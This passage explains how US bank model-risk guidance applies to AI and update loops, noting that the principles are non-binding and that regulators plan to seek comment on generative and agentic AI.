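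The guidance says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools the guidance does not cover. It still applies to other kinds of AI, such as an ordinary statistical credit model. Some of its principles would fit update loops well. One is to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. Another is to limit a model's use or monitor it more closely when a bank urgently needs to use it before testing is complete.

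These principles are not binding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, states that it will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. The Federal Reserve adds that regulators may still act if poor model risk management leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the regulators promised to ask for public comment "in the near future" on how banks should manage the risks of AI, including generative and agentic models.
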